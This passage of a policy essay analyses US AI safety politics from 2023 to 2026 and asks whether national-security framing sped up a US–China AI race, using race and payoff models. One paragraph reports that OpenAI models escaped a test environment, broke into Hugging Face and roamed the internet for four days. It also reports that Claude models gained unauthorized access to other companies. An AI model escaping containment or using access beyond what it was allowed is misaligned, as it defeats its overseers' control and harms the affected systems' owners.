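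Shared concern has also spread outside Congress. In September, ARI (2026) published a letter to Senate leaders that called the risks catastrophic and "plausibly existential". Its signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a left-leaning consumer group, to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Bannon and 60 others, including about three dozen church leaders, wrote to Trump asking for mandatory government approval of frontier models, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*.

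Trump and Speaker Mike Johnson, the two men with the most power over the outcome, did not share the concern. Roll Call reports that in September Trump called the issue a "hoax". Johnson thought that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium on development would make America lose its edge over China. No bill seemed to have enough support to pass.

### The 99–1 vote

Supporters of AI regulation in both parties won on July 1, 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill. The version the House passed would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. Ted Cruz's Senate version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the moratorium.

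The senators agreed less than the margin suggests. Cruz, who had backed the moratorium, voted to remove it once he had plainly lost. The 99 senators who don't want to forbid state laws may still disagree about what those laws should contain.

Security concerns had little to do with the result. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who proposed the amendment, had first agreed with Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws protecting children and performers' likenesses. She withdrew from that compromise after deciding the exemptions were too weak. Seventeen Republican governors objected that the federal government was taking away states' power to protect their citizens. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the House bill, said she hadn't known it contained the moratorium and would have voted no because the moratorium violated states' rights.

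AI safety groups had joined the campaign against the moratorium, and they gained from its defeat because states could keep passing laws on frontier models. But Leicht describes them as one member among many in an alliance with child safety groups, trade unions and populists. He doubts that most of the others would ever trade away state laws for a narrow federal law on catastrophic risk. The alliance had agreed to block the moratorium but had no common view on what to pass. This is partly why it was so hard to win support for the Obernolte–Trahan draft a year later.

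The states' defenders won again that December. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes Thune, the Senate majority leader, calling the block "controversial" and both sides "dug in". Days later Trump acted alone, ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and asking his advisers to draft legislation overriding them.

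Trump told the advisers to leave child safety laws alone but made no such exception for laws against catastrophic risk. If politicians exempt the causes whose supporters they are most afraid to offend, child safety had much stronger backing among Republicans in 2025 than catastrophic risk did, two years after advocates began presenting AI catastrophe as a threat to the nation.

### What became law

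Congress has passed an AI law with almost no opposition, but it addresses sexual images rather than catastrophic risk. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which passed the House 409 to 2 and which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Another bill, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, passed the Senate on January 13, 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe's legislative tracker (2026).

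Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, who sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act in the Senate, tried to agree with Thune on an AI safety bill in September 2026. They considered a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also override state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

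By the end of the month the talks had stalled. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said that there was still no bipartisan agreement and that he was frustrated. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, had given feedback in the past but was not taking part in the talks in mid-September. She opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard.

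The same Republican and Democrat succeeded with a bill on faked pornography but stalled on an AI safety bill, so distrust between the parties can't be the whole obstacle. Faked pornography has victims whom a senator can invite to a hearing, and few people defend it. The safety bill would have let an official stop some of the country's most valuable companies from selling their main product, and describing the danger as a security threat doesn't reduce that power.

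The two parties have agreed more easily on non-binding measures. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously to give the government's AI testing centre a permanent legal basis, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year. Obernolte called this insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. The committee approved several other AI bills the same day, many of which would set up voluntary guidelines or training programmes.

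The binding rules for frontier developers in the United States come from the states. Lieu says California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on oversight and transparency. Democrats control the governorship and both legislative chambers in all three. According to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026), California also decided in 2026 to certify independent organizations to assess new frontier models.

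These laws are good evidence for the argument that one committed party could be enough. However, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state proposals failed, as California's SB 1047 did in 2024, and that the ones that passed mostly resemble what companies were already doing. Congress could also override all of these laws if it agreed on terms.

### What survived the change of president

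Trump revoked Biden's requirement that developers report large training runs on his first day in office, but he did not close the AI Safety Institute. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which he described as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

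The AI Safety Institute lost "safety" from its name but kept much of its work. Lutnick wanted the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). His examples were dangers of misuse and did not include loss of control, which Biden's 2024 memorandum had asked the institute to test for.

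Observers disagreed about what the change meant. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, took the survival of the institute's core mission as a sign of bipartisan support. His employer, ARI, lobbies for AI safety and had a reason to see continuity. Carvao (2025), at Harvard, thought the new name marked a shift from long-term risk to speed and global competition. Both could be right, because the staff might run similar tests for a government that had become less willing to act on the results.

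Lutnick's own explanation weakens the claim that security language protected the institute. He complained that national security had long been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation, CIO Dive reported. But he then justified the centre by its work on cyberattacks and weapons. He seems to have accepted security as a reason to test models but not to regulate companies.

Later policy followed the same division. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed the July 2025 plan for recognizing that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national-security risks. The plan directed the renamed centre to work with developers to evaluate those risks, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but did not require companies to take part.

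In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". A fellow's proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) describes the order in detail. Under the order, security agencies write classified tests of what models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold, and their developers are asked to give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing the models to selected partners.

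Biden required companies to report, whereas Trump's scheme asks them for early access and lets them refuse. In practice, refusing could still hurt a company, as OpenAI found when it staggered the rollout of GPT-5.6 that month. But the government's power to insist comes from the president's temper and his control of contracts, and a successor could give up that power without revoking anything.

Outsiders can't judge how well the testing works. The White House said in August that it had finished the framework but did not publish it. LaCasse reports that more than two dozen groups from the left and the right asked for the details, and that another organization sued to get them.

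The renamed centre, the Action Plan and Executive Order 14409 all kept security content. The House committee's bill would too, though it would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Trump's December 2025 order against state laws contains no comparable security testing. The changes went beyond wording, since tests for weapons and cyberattacks survived the change of president but companies' duty to report did not.

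### How opinion divided

Public support for AI development has also fallen since 2024, which is not what the advocates hoped for. Since April 18 of that year, a sociologist's automated survey has asked 11 Americans a day how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence", and 8,551 people had answered by May 31, 2026. In *Support for AI Development*, Jones (2026) converted their answers to a scale from −3 to 3, on which average support fell from 0.99 over the first 30 days to 0.46 over the last 30.

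Support rose until about April 2025 and has since fallen by nearly one point a year. It changed at different rates in the two parties, and from December 2024 onwards, average support was higher among Republicans than among Democrats.

Trump had won the presidency the month before, and Republicans had won both chambers of Congress. Jones suggests, as a hypothesis for further study, that people may be more comfortable with a powerful technology when their own side controls the government. One election isn't enough to distinguish this effect from that of other events at about the same time, such as the heads of large technology companies reconciling with Trump. A Democratic victory in 2028 would be a much better test, because if Jones is right, Democrats should then be more comfortable with AI than Republicans.

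His respondents are also not a cross-section of the country, because he recruits them through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. He surveys eleven people a day, or about 330 a month, so each party's monthly average is based on perhaps 100 to 150 answers. But the lead has lasted for well over a year, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

People can support AI development without opposing precautions. Judging by the 2026 surveys from Change Research and from Toscano and Stone, Republican and Democratic voters differ in degree over safety rules, and they are closer to each other than either group is to Trump.

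Some people in AI safety think AI will divide the parties more sharply by 2028 whatever the movement does, simply because it will matter much more to voters. They think the movement's framing and choice of allies have had little effect. They would rather pass useful bills quietly, before the public takes sides. The House Science Committee's unanimous vote fits this approach, since few voters probably noticed it. But leaders can also let a bill die more easily when few voters are paying attention.

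### The effect of frightening new models

In December 2025, Trump issued an order against state AI laws, and in June 2026 he issued one for testing frontier models. The security argument already existed in December, but the technology had since changed. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities".

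On May 4, Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan published an appeal in *The New York Times* titled "This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I." Ball had advised the Trump White House on AI policy, and Buchanan had been Biden's AI adviser. According to AI Law Wiki's (2026) summary of the article, they wrote that they disagreed on plenty, but that the national-security implications of AI "deserve a careful and bipartisan government response". They asked for tighter export controls on advanced chips and mandatory safety audits of frontier models.

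Advisers to rival presidents had agreed on a binding rule, but the security framing alone can't explain why Ball now wanted compulsory audits. He already knew the security argument well in 2024, and in November of that year he did not yet favour strict regulation. Eighteen months of progress in AI probably explain the change. Neither man was in office when they agreed, and the order Trump signed the next month made nothing compulsory.

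Then in July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Lieu, they roamed the internet for four days. Anthropic searched its own records and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other companies. Lieu and Moran's shutdown bill followed soon after. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning that the race to build self-improving AI might end in human extinction. LaCasse cites sources who said this was the main reason for the talks between Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune.

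Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, attributes the burst of bipartisan bills in 2026 to crisis, and compares it with the large bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns that Congress passed after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. On timing alone, frightening events explain the burst far better than framing does, because advocates had been using security language for three years and most of the bills appeared within about four months.

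Timing doesn't explain everything, since Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938 ten months before the Hugging Face attack, and the Action Plan came out nine months before Mythos. The frame may also have influenced how alarmed politicians responded. A model that breaks into computers is a familiar kind of problem to the National Security Agency, and Trump, who had promised to leave the industry alone, was willing to have the agency test for it. When people told him that AI might escape human control, he called it a hoax. Yet the July attack was a loss of control as well as a cyberattack. The testing programme covered the dangers that security agencies already understood, while bills to address the others did not receive a vote.

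Hawley and Blumenthal tried to connect the two. In their letter pressing for a vote, they argued that swarms of rogue agents had removed "lingering doubts" about the threat to the country's cyber infrastructure. Solender reports that Johnson nevertheless signalled that the House would not act before its six-week recess.

### Whether advocates should have insisted on sponsors from both parties

If frightening models and Trump's views account for most of this, advocates may have had little influence on it. Some still think the movement made an avoidable mistake in 2023. An advocate who had spent years lobbying Congress argued that AI safety groups should have endorsed only policies with a sponsor from each party. Biden's executive order could not have met that standard, because a president signs an order alone.

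The advocate also thought the order had achieved too little to justify its downsides. A company could report that its model looked dangerous and then release it anyway. Only a law could have prevented that, and the movement had made legislators less willing to pass one by going around them to get the order.

Others replied that hardly anyone in 2023 expected Congress to do anything significant soon, so people who believed time was short had good reason to accept executive action. Requiring companies to report bad test results also gives them an incentive to avoid such results, and the order made it more normal to discuss overseeing the training of models as well as their release. Someone else doubted that Republican opposition would last. The advocate tended to agree, having met Republican staffers in 2025 who were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risk and were waiting to learn Trump's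 position. The advocate did not pursue the argument about the order's merits and instead made the weaker claim that seeking bipartisan support does no harm.

Biden's order doesn't seem to have driven Republicans away for long. Less than six months after the order, Romney and Moran of Kansas signed the four senators' framework, which borrowed the order's computing threshold. By 2026 Obernolte, Hawley and Moran of Texas were all sponsoring bills. The rule of having sponsors from both parties has achieved little. The four senators' bill expired at the end of its Congress. S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act both have sponsors from each party, but Congress went into the November 2026 election without passing either.

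The AI Safety Institute is harder for the advocate to explain. Biden's administration set it up without a vote from either party, and Trump's administration kept it under another name. The reporting duty, which Biden's administration introduced the same week, is gone. Both began as one-party policies, so the lack of Republican sponsors can't explain why only the institute survived. A better explanation is that policies fare worse when they compel companies to act. This rule is tentative because there are so few cases, but it also fits the unanimous vote for the testing centre and the stalled talks over a duty of care.

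Bills that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, thinks the members elected in November are keen to regulate AI but will face a veto from a president who wants light regulation. He hopes this will push them towards modest rules. Sponsors from both parties can help a bill reach 60 votes in the Senate, but overriding a veto would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House. A large number of Republicans would have to vote against a president of their own party on a danger he has told their voters is a hoax.

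## Whether security language sped up the AI race

By late 2026, advocates had spent more than three years describing AI catastrophe in terms of security and competition with China, and Congress had still not required AI developers to guard against it. Some critics think this language was worse than ineffective because it encouraged the United States and China to race each other, and so made a catastrophe more likely.

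The charge rests on four premises:

1. Security language made politicians think more about rivalry with China.
2. Rivalry leads developers and governments to take fewer precautions.
3. The rivalry would have been noticeably weaker if advocates had not used this language.
4. The extra danger outweighed the support that the language won for precautions.

Someone can accept the first two and still reject the charge, because rivalry could be dangerous without being the advocates' doing.

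### What politicians heard

The most direct evidence that security language turns attention to China is an anecdote. One advocate who met congressional staff avoided talking about arms races or weapons, according to a friend who described the meetings online. He thought that hearing those terms from other people had in some cases made staffers less worried about catastrophe and keener to expand AI's capabilities to "outcompete China". He talked instead about systems that nobody could control and about competitors cutting precautions to keep up with one another. One staffer still told him that the United States simply needed to innovate as much as possible, and that safety shouldn't get in the way.

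This is a second-hand account of a few offices, and the staffers may have wanted to beat China before anyone visited them. Still, the account fits Wasil's worry that Washington responds to a dangerous technology by trying to develop it first. Experiments on the public had mixed results. Mentioning a rival had a clear effect in Gallup's poll, but an official's call to stay ahead of China had little effect in GovAI's.

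The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission gave critics a better example in November 2024. According to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, the commission's top recommendation that year was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. But Congress had created the commission in 2000 to study how economic ties with China affect national security, so its members already had reason to think about rivalry without prompting from advocates. The recommendation also had little immediate effect. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, observed a month later that most American politicians still wanted a general technological advantage over China, which is different from a race to superintelligence.

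Aschenbrenner called his position "AGI realism", and two of its tenets are that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must lead. One critic accepted that governments would keep treating AI as a security issue, but thought people could still influence which parts of AI were treated that way. The critic wanted the security label limited to the open release of dangerous models, sudden jumps in capability and the use of AI in weapons, rather than applied to AI progress in general. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Americans focused on the company's nationality, but the critic thought they should have worried more that anyone in the world could download the model.

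Researchers distinguished between an AI race and talk of one before ChatGPT was released. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) assessed the dangers of each, including corner-cutting on safety and a higher risk of conflict, and looked for ways of describing AI that would encourage collaboration. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) warned that the "AI arms race" narrative was itself introducing new risks. Advocates who adopted the language in 2023 could have known about the objection, which both academics and a defence think tank had raised.

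### The security dilemma

In international relations, a security dilemma is a situation in which states that only want to be safe end up threatening each other. One country builds a weapon to defend itself. Its neighbour can't be sure the weapon is only for defence, so it builds one too. The first country takes this as proof that the neighbour was dangerous and builds more. Both are now less secure than when they started.

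AI could produce a severe case of this. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Each government may therefore reach a different view of who is ahead. They add that much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims, so an AI race would aggravate the dispute most likely to lead to war between China and the United States.

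Talk of an AI race can start one before anyone builds anything. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that American officials who treat AI as a race may be creating the race they describe, because each country takes the other's extra spending as a sign of aggression. Their argument assumes that China was not already racing, and the evidence on that is mixed. Rendall and his colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the story of a race for global dominance began as "a fiction", promoted almost entirely in the West. Transformer notes that the Chinese government's main AI strategy does not mention AGI and focuses on using AI across the economy.

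In China, Xi Jinping was telling officials in 2018 to occupy the "high ground" in AI. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that competition has weakened Chinese regulation too. China's final rules on chatbots, completed in July 2023, kept strict controls on content but dropped a licensing requirement that was in the draft. Abiri concedes that the evidence on Chinese motives is circumstantial, since Beijing holds no open hearings. The timing of the rules also matters, because advocates in Washington had barely begun to use security language by July 2023.

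American talk of an AI race may make safety harder to promote in China. Transformer reported that at a Shanghai meeting in July 2025, shortly after the White House released its AI Action Plan, a Chinese participant complained about the plan's opening line, which says the United States is in a race for global dominance. The participant said the line made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. But it came from the Trump administration, not from AI safety advocates.

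### A model of corner-cutting

The security dilemma explains why rivals build more, but not why they build less carefully. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, addressed this with a small mathematical model, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. It has five variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*. When *μ* is large, skill matters more to winning than taking risks does.
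- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *μ* is the highest possible capability.
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's victory.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so a team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

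If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, all the teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team then lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and a rival's victory is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so it gains the difference, *se*, whenever the cut turns a loss into a win. Its expected gain is therefore *εse*/*μ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

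Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost:

*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. With two teams and *μ* set at 1, both choose complete safety when enmity is 0.5. When enmity is 0.75, safety falls to about 0.67 and the chance of disaster is one in three. When enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is one in two. The technology and the teams' skill are the same in all three cases, but greater enmity makes a rival's victory look worse, so each team will accept more danger to prevent it.

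Persuading American officials that a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as extinction therefore raises *e* to 1, unless they already thought it would be worse. Mark Beall's argument, that a superintelligence built by any nation could cause an existential crisis, could move *e* in either direction. It lowers *e* for a hawk who would rather risk a disaster than let China win, since it equates the two outcomes, but it could raise *e* for a listener who had not thought much about China.

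In the model, when every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety is *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team and *e* is enmity. A longer lead makes the winner safer, as Aschenbrenner claimed, but greater enmity makes it less safe. If a campaign for chip controls doubles both the American lead and enmity, the leader takes the same precautions as before.

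Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that information can be dangerous. With two teams, *μ* at 1 and enmity at 1, the chance of disaster is one in two when nobody knows anyone's capability and two in three when everybody knows everyone's, because a leader who can see a close rival cuts precautions to stay ahead. Their calculations left out agreements between teams, though they did warn that secrecy could get in the way of building trust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that agree to go slowly. If a firm's progress stays hidden for longer, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking the agreement more tempting. The secrecy that security agencies bring may therefore reduce the risk when nobody is cooperating but increase it once somebody tries to.

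Their model is too simple to show how much danger any particular speech adds, because its teams choose their precautions once and no government can force them to be careful. It is also unclear whom the teams represent. In the passage quoted in *The three main doctrines*, Ó hÉigeartaigh says the real race to AGI is between companies based mostly in the United States. A speech about China won't make OpenAI mind more if Anthropic wins. But it could affect whether the government requires both companies to take the same precautions, and such a requirement would largely remove their reason to cut precautions.

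*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how racing could reduce safety even if no developer deliberately skipped a precaution. Safety researchers need time to study AI systems at each level of ability. If developers move through those levels faster, researchers will have learned less by the time the most dangerous systems arrive.

### Whether anyone can win

Max Tegmark questioned whether the AI race was an arms race in *The Hopium Wars: the AGI Entente Delusion*, his October 2024 reply to Amodei's entente proposal. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but in what Tegmark called a suicide race, both sides lose massively if either one finishes. He thought the race to AGI was a suicide race because developers were closer to building AGI than to controlling it.

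Tegmark instead wanted countries to develop "tool AI", AI that people can control and use for specific purposes such as designing medicines. AGI would have to wait until its makers could show it was safe, as drug companies must before selling a new drug. Regulators would require numerical estimates of risk, as they do for nuclear reactors, whose risk of meltdown must be below 0.0001% a year. Tegmark thought the United States and China could each adopt such rules out of self-interest and coordinate afterwards. This avoids having to negotiate a treaty first, but a government that expects to keep control of AGI would not share his view of its interests.

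One of Tegmark's readers suspected that Tegmark's real disagreement with Amodei was over which disaster was more likely. Amodei had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% to 25%, and the reader guessed that he thought permanent authoritarian rule was considerably more likely if democracies did nothing. People who think loss of control is the greater danger will agree with Tegmark. If the reader guessed Amodei's views correctly, that would explain why two people who both feared losing control of AI came to opposite conclusions about racing.

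Katzke and Futerman tried to avoid this dispute by accepting the assumptions of people who wanted to race. If superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, they argued, a nuclear-armed rival who saw it coming would have reason to attack the data centres before they were finished. Losing control of a system that could defeat every army on Earth would be as dangerous as anything China might do. And if the system did obey its makers, the few people in charge of it could overpower the rest of the American government. If the advantage were large but not decisive, all three dangers would be smaller, but the reason to race would also be weaker.

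One analysis concluded that two well-informed countries would face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In its illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

If *q* is the chance that the other country holds back, restraint is worth 10*q* on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. With these numbers, restraint is better whenever *q* is more than one in nine, so a little trust is enough. But if officials value winning alone at 12 instead of 2, racing is better whatever the other country does. That is a prisoner's dilemma, where both countries race and both end up worse off than if neither had.

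Security language could plausibly make China seem less trustworthy and an American victory more valuable. Even a small shift in such beliefs might change whether the United States builds superintelligence. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise. If it regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it builds. If it put the chance of China building it at 5%, it would hold back. AI Impacts, a research group, made a similar point by saying that if somebody claims they must risk your family's lives to win a chess championship, it matters a great deal whether they are really in one.

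Arbel and Tokson reached the same conclusion as Katzke and Futerman from nearly the opposite assumption. They doubt that any lead will last, because ideas spread quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that spends longer working through a problem before it answers. OpenAI said little about its methods, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. On this view, faster American progress also speeds up China's. Arbel and Tokson accept that only a few countries or companies have been able to make some technologies for decades, such as stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, but those depend on factories and skills that are hard to copy.

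They also say that, unlike the race to the Moon, competition in AI has no finish line. The main exception would be AI that improves itself, but they reply that returns usually diminish and that chips and electricity will limit the leader. That reply was reasonable in May 2026, but it looks less secure since Amodei reported faster progress in September.

### Race slogans against regulation

The models show how rivalry could weaken precautions, and in practice opponents of regulation have used rivalry as an argument. Abiri calls the belief that a country should give up safety rules now to get ahead, and fix the problems later, the "Regulation Sacrifice". In submissions to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI warned that state AI laws might undermine national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Politicians in both parties have warned about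 falling behind China, including Ted Cruz and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate.

The campaign to bar states from enforcing their own AI laws relied heavily on the argument that the United States was competing with China. Arbel and Tokson quote the head of an industry group who called the ten-year moratorium "important in the race against China", and advertisements saying that "we can't let China get the upper hand". A year earlier, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had said that California's SB 1047, which would have required safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI".

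The slogans were popular, but their effect is much less clear. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his main stated objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. A politician might have hidden a worry about China behind a more technical reason, but these two cases don't show that race slogans decide votes.

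The better evidence comes from the Pentagon, where Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to put AI into a range of military systems and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Military leaders have always had to weigh speed against reliability, and his order concerned military use of AI, so it isn't direct evidence of how companies train it. Still, a senior official explicitly put the rivalry ahead of a safety precaution, almost exactly as the critics predicted.

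Security language has also supported precautions. Trump's June 2026 testing programme exists because officials feared cyberattacks. Abiri himself argues for regulation on national-security grounds, saying that a country without safety rules gives its enemies tools for propaganda and biological weapons. Arbel and Tokson want America to lead in making reliable, safe AI. Security language seems to weaken precautions mainly when the danger is that another country will develop advanced AI first, and much less when the danger is what the technology might do.

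Some speakers made both arguments at once. In his July 2023 Senate testimony, Amodei warned of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years. He also argued that if the United States paused, it would hand power to adversaries who did not share its values. The first point was a reason to regulate and the second was a reason not to pause, but a senator could remember just one of them.

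### Who else was talking about a race

Advocates' best defence is that the race talk began without them. Transformer traces it to 2017, when China announced its aim to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2018, when the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's handling of private data, he warned about Chinese competitors. In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment, and the chip controls followed in October 2022.

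All of this happened before the advocates of 2023 began their meetings. But the AI safety community already had some influence on policy towards China, before most of its members had thought about how to talk to Republicans. Jason Matheny, one of the people whose work led to the chip controls, had researched existential risk at Oxford. Several of those people had worked at CSET, which had received funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks and a major funder of AI safety. Transformer gets most of its money from the same foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate these connections.

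Companies and investors have had far more money to spend on the message. The super PAC Leading the Future, which Andreessen Horowitz launched with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised over $100 million and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, which had military contracts, ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling Trump that America must win "the AI War". Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission that proposed the Manhattan Project for AGI, also had a link to the industry, as an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a defence contractor.

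The critics have a stronger case about the goal of the race than about its existence. Before 2023, American officials mostly worried about military AI and economic leadership. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT, three more specific ideas became popular among them: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain a lasting advantage. People worried about AI catastrophe had been discussing these ideas for years. Nick Bostrom, who helped develop the race model, had popularized the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Aschenbrenner and Amodei then used these ideas to argue for winning the race.

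Trump's advisers, however, kept racing even after several of them rejected the idea that AGI was near. Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI, called the idea a distraction. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. If officials can believe in the race without believing that AGI is near, they didn't need AI safety advocates to persuade them to race. Without these ideas, though, the Biden administration might have competed with China less single-mindedly.

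Leaving out China would not have avoided the problem entirely. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime industry critic, complains in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that predictions of imminent AGI were wrong and were influential "not in a good way". His claim that they were wrong looks weaker now, but his complaint about their influence is plausible. Warning people that a machine could overpower humanity also tells them that it would be extraordinarily powerful, and some of them will want it. Critics can therefore blame security language only for any acceleration beyond what such warnings would have caused anyway.

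The case that security language sped up the AI race is weak for someone like Wasil, who spoke to staffers in private about global risks. It is stronger for Aschenbrenner and Amodei, because they told large audiences that America had to develop advanced AI first.

### Weighing the gain against the harm

Even if security language sped up the AI race somewhat, it could still have been worth using, provided it helped pass a good enough law. Nobody has measured either effect, but a calculation with invented numbers can illustrate how large the harm would have to be to outweigh the benefit.

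Suppose a law would cut the risk of catastrophe by 30%, and security framing raises its chance of passing from 10% to 30%. Without the framing, the expected risk is 1 − (0.1 × 0.3), or 0.97 of what it would be with no chance of a law. With the framing, it is 1 − (0.3 × 0.3), or 0.91. But the framing may also raise the underlying risk by some fraction *x*, making the expected risk 0.91 × (1 + *x*). The framing therefore lowers the expected risk only if 1 + *x* is less than 0.97/0.91, or about 1.066, which means it raises the underlying risk by less than about 6.6% in relative terms. If the underlying risk was 10% to begin with, the limit is about 10.66%.

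If the law cuts risk by a fraction *k* and the framing raises its chance of passing from *p* to *r*, the framing lowers expected risk as long as any resulting speed-up in the AI race raises risk by a fraction smaller than *k*(*r* − *p*)/(1 − *kr*).

| Cut in risk from the law | Chance of passing, without and with the framing | Largest affordable increase in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% and 30% | 6.6% |
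| 30% | 10% and 15% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 10% and 30% | 2.1% |
| 60% | 10% and 30% | 14.6% |
| 30% | 10% and 60% | 18.3% |

Security framing that speeds up the AI race considerably is worthwhile only if it greatly improves a law's chances of passing or the law is very good. The record in Congress since 2023 suggests that the framing improved those chances only modestly, so advocates' situation is closer to the second row than the last.

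The table also assumes that the same law passes with or without security framing. The four senators dropped loss of control from their bill, so the framing may lead to a narrower law. Suppose the broad law, which cuts risk by 30%, has a 10% chance of passing without the framing, and a narrow law that cuts risk by 10% has a 30% chance of passing with it. The expected risk is then 0.97 in both cases, so the framing is a mistake if it increases racing by any amount.

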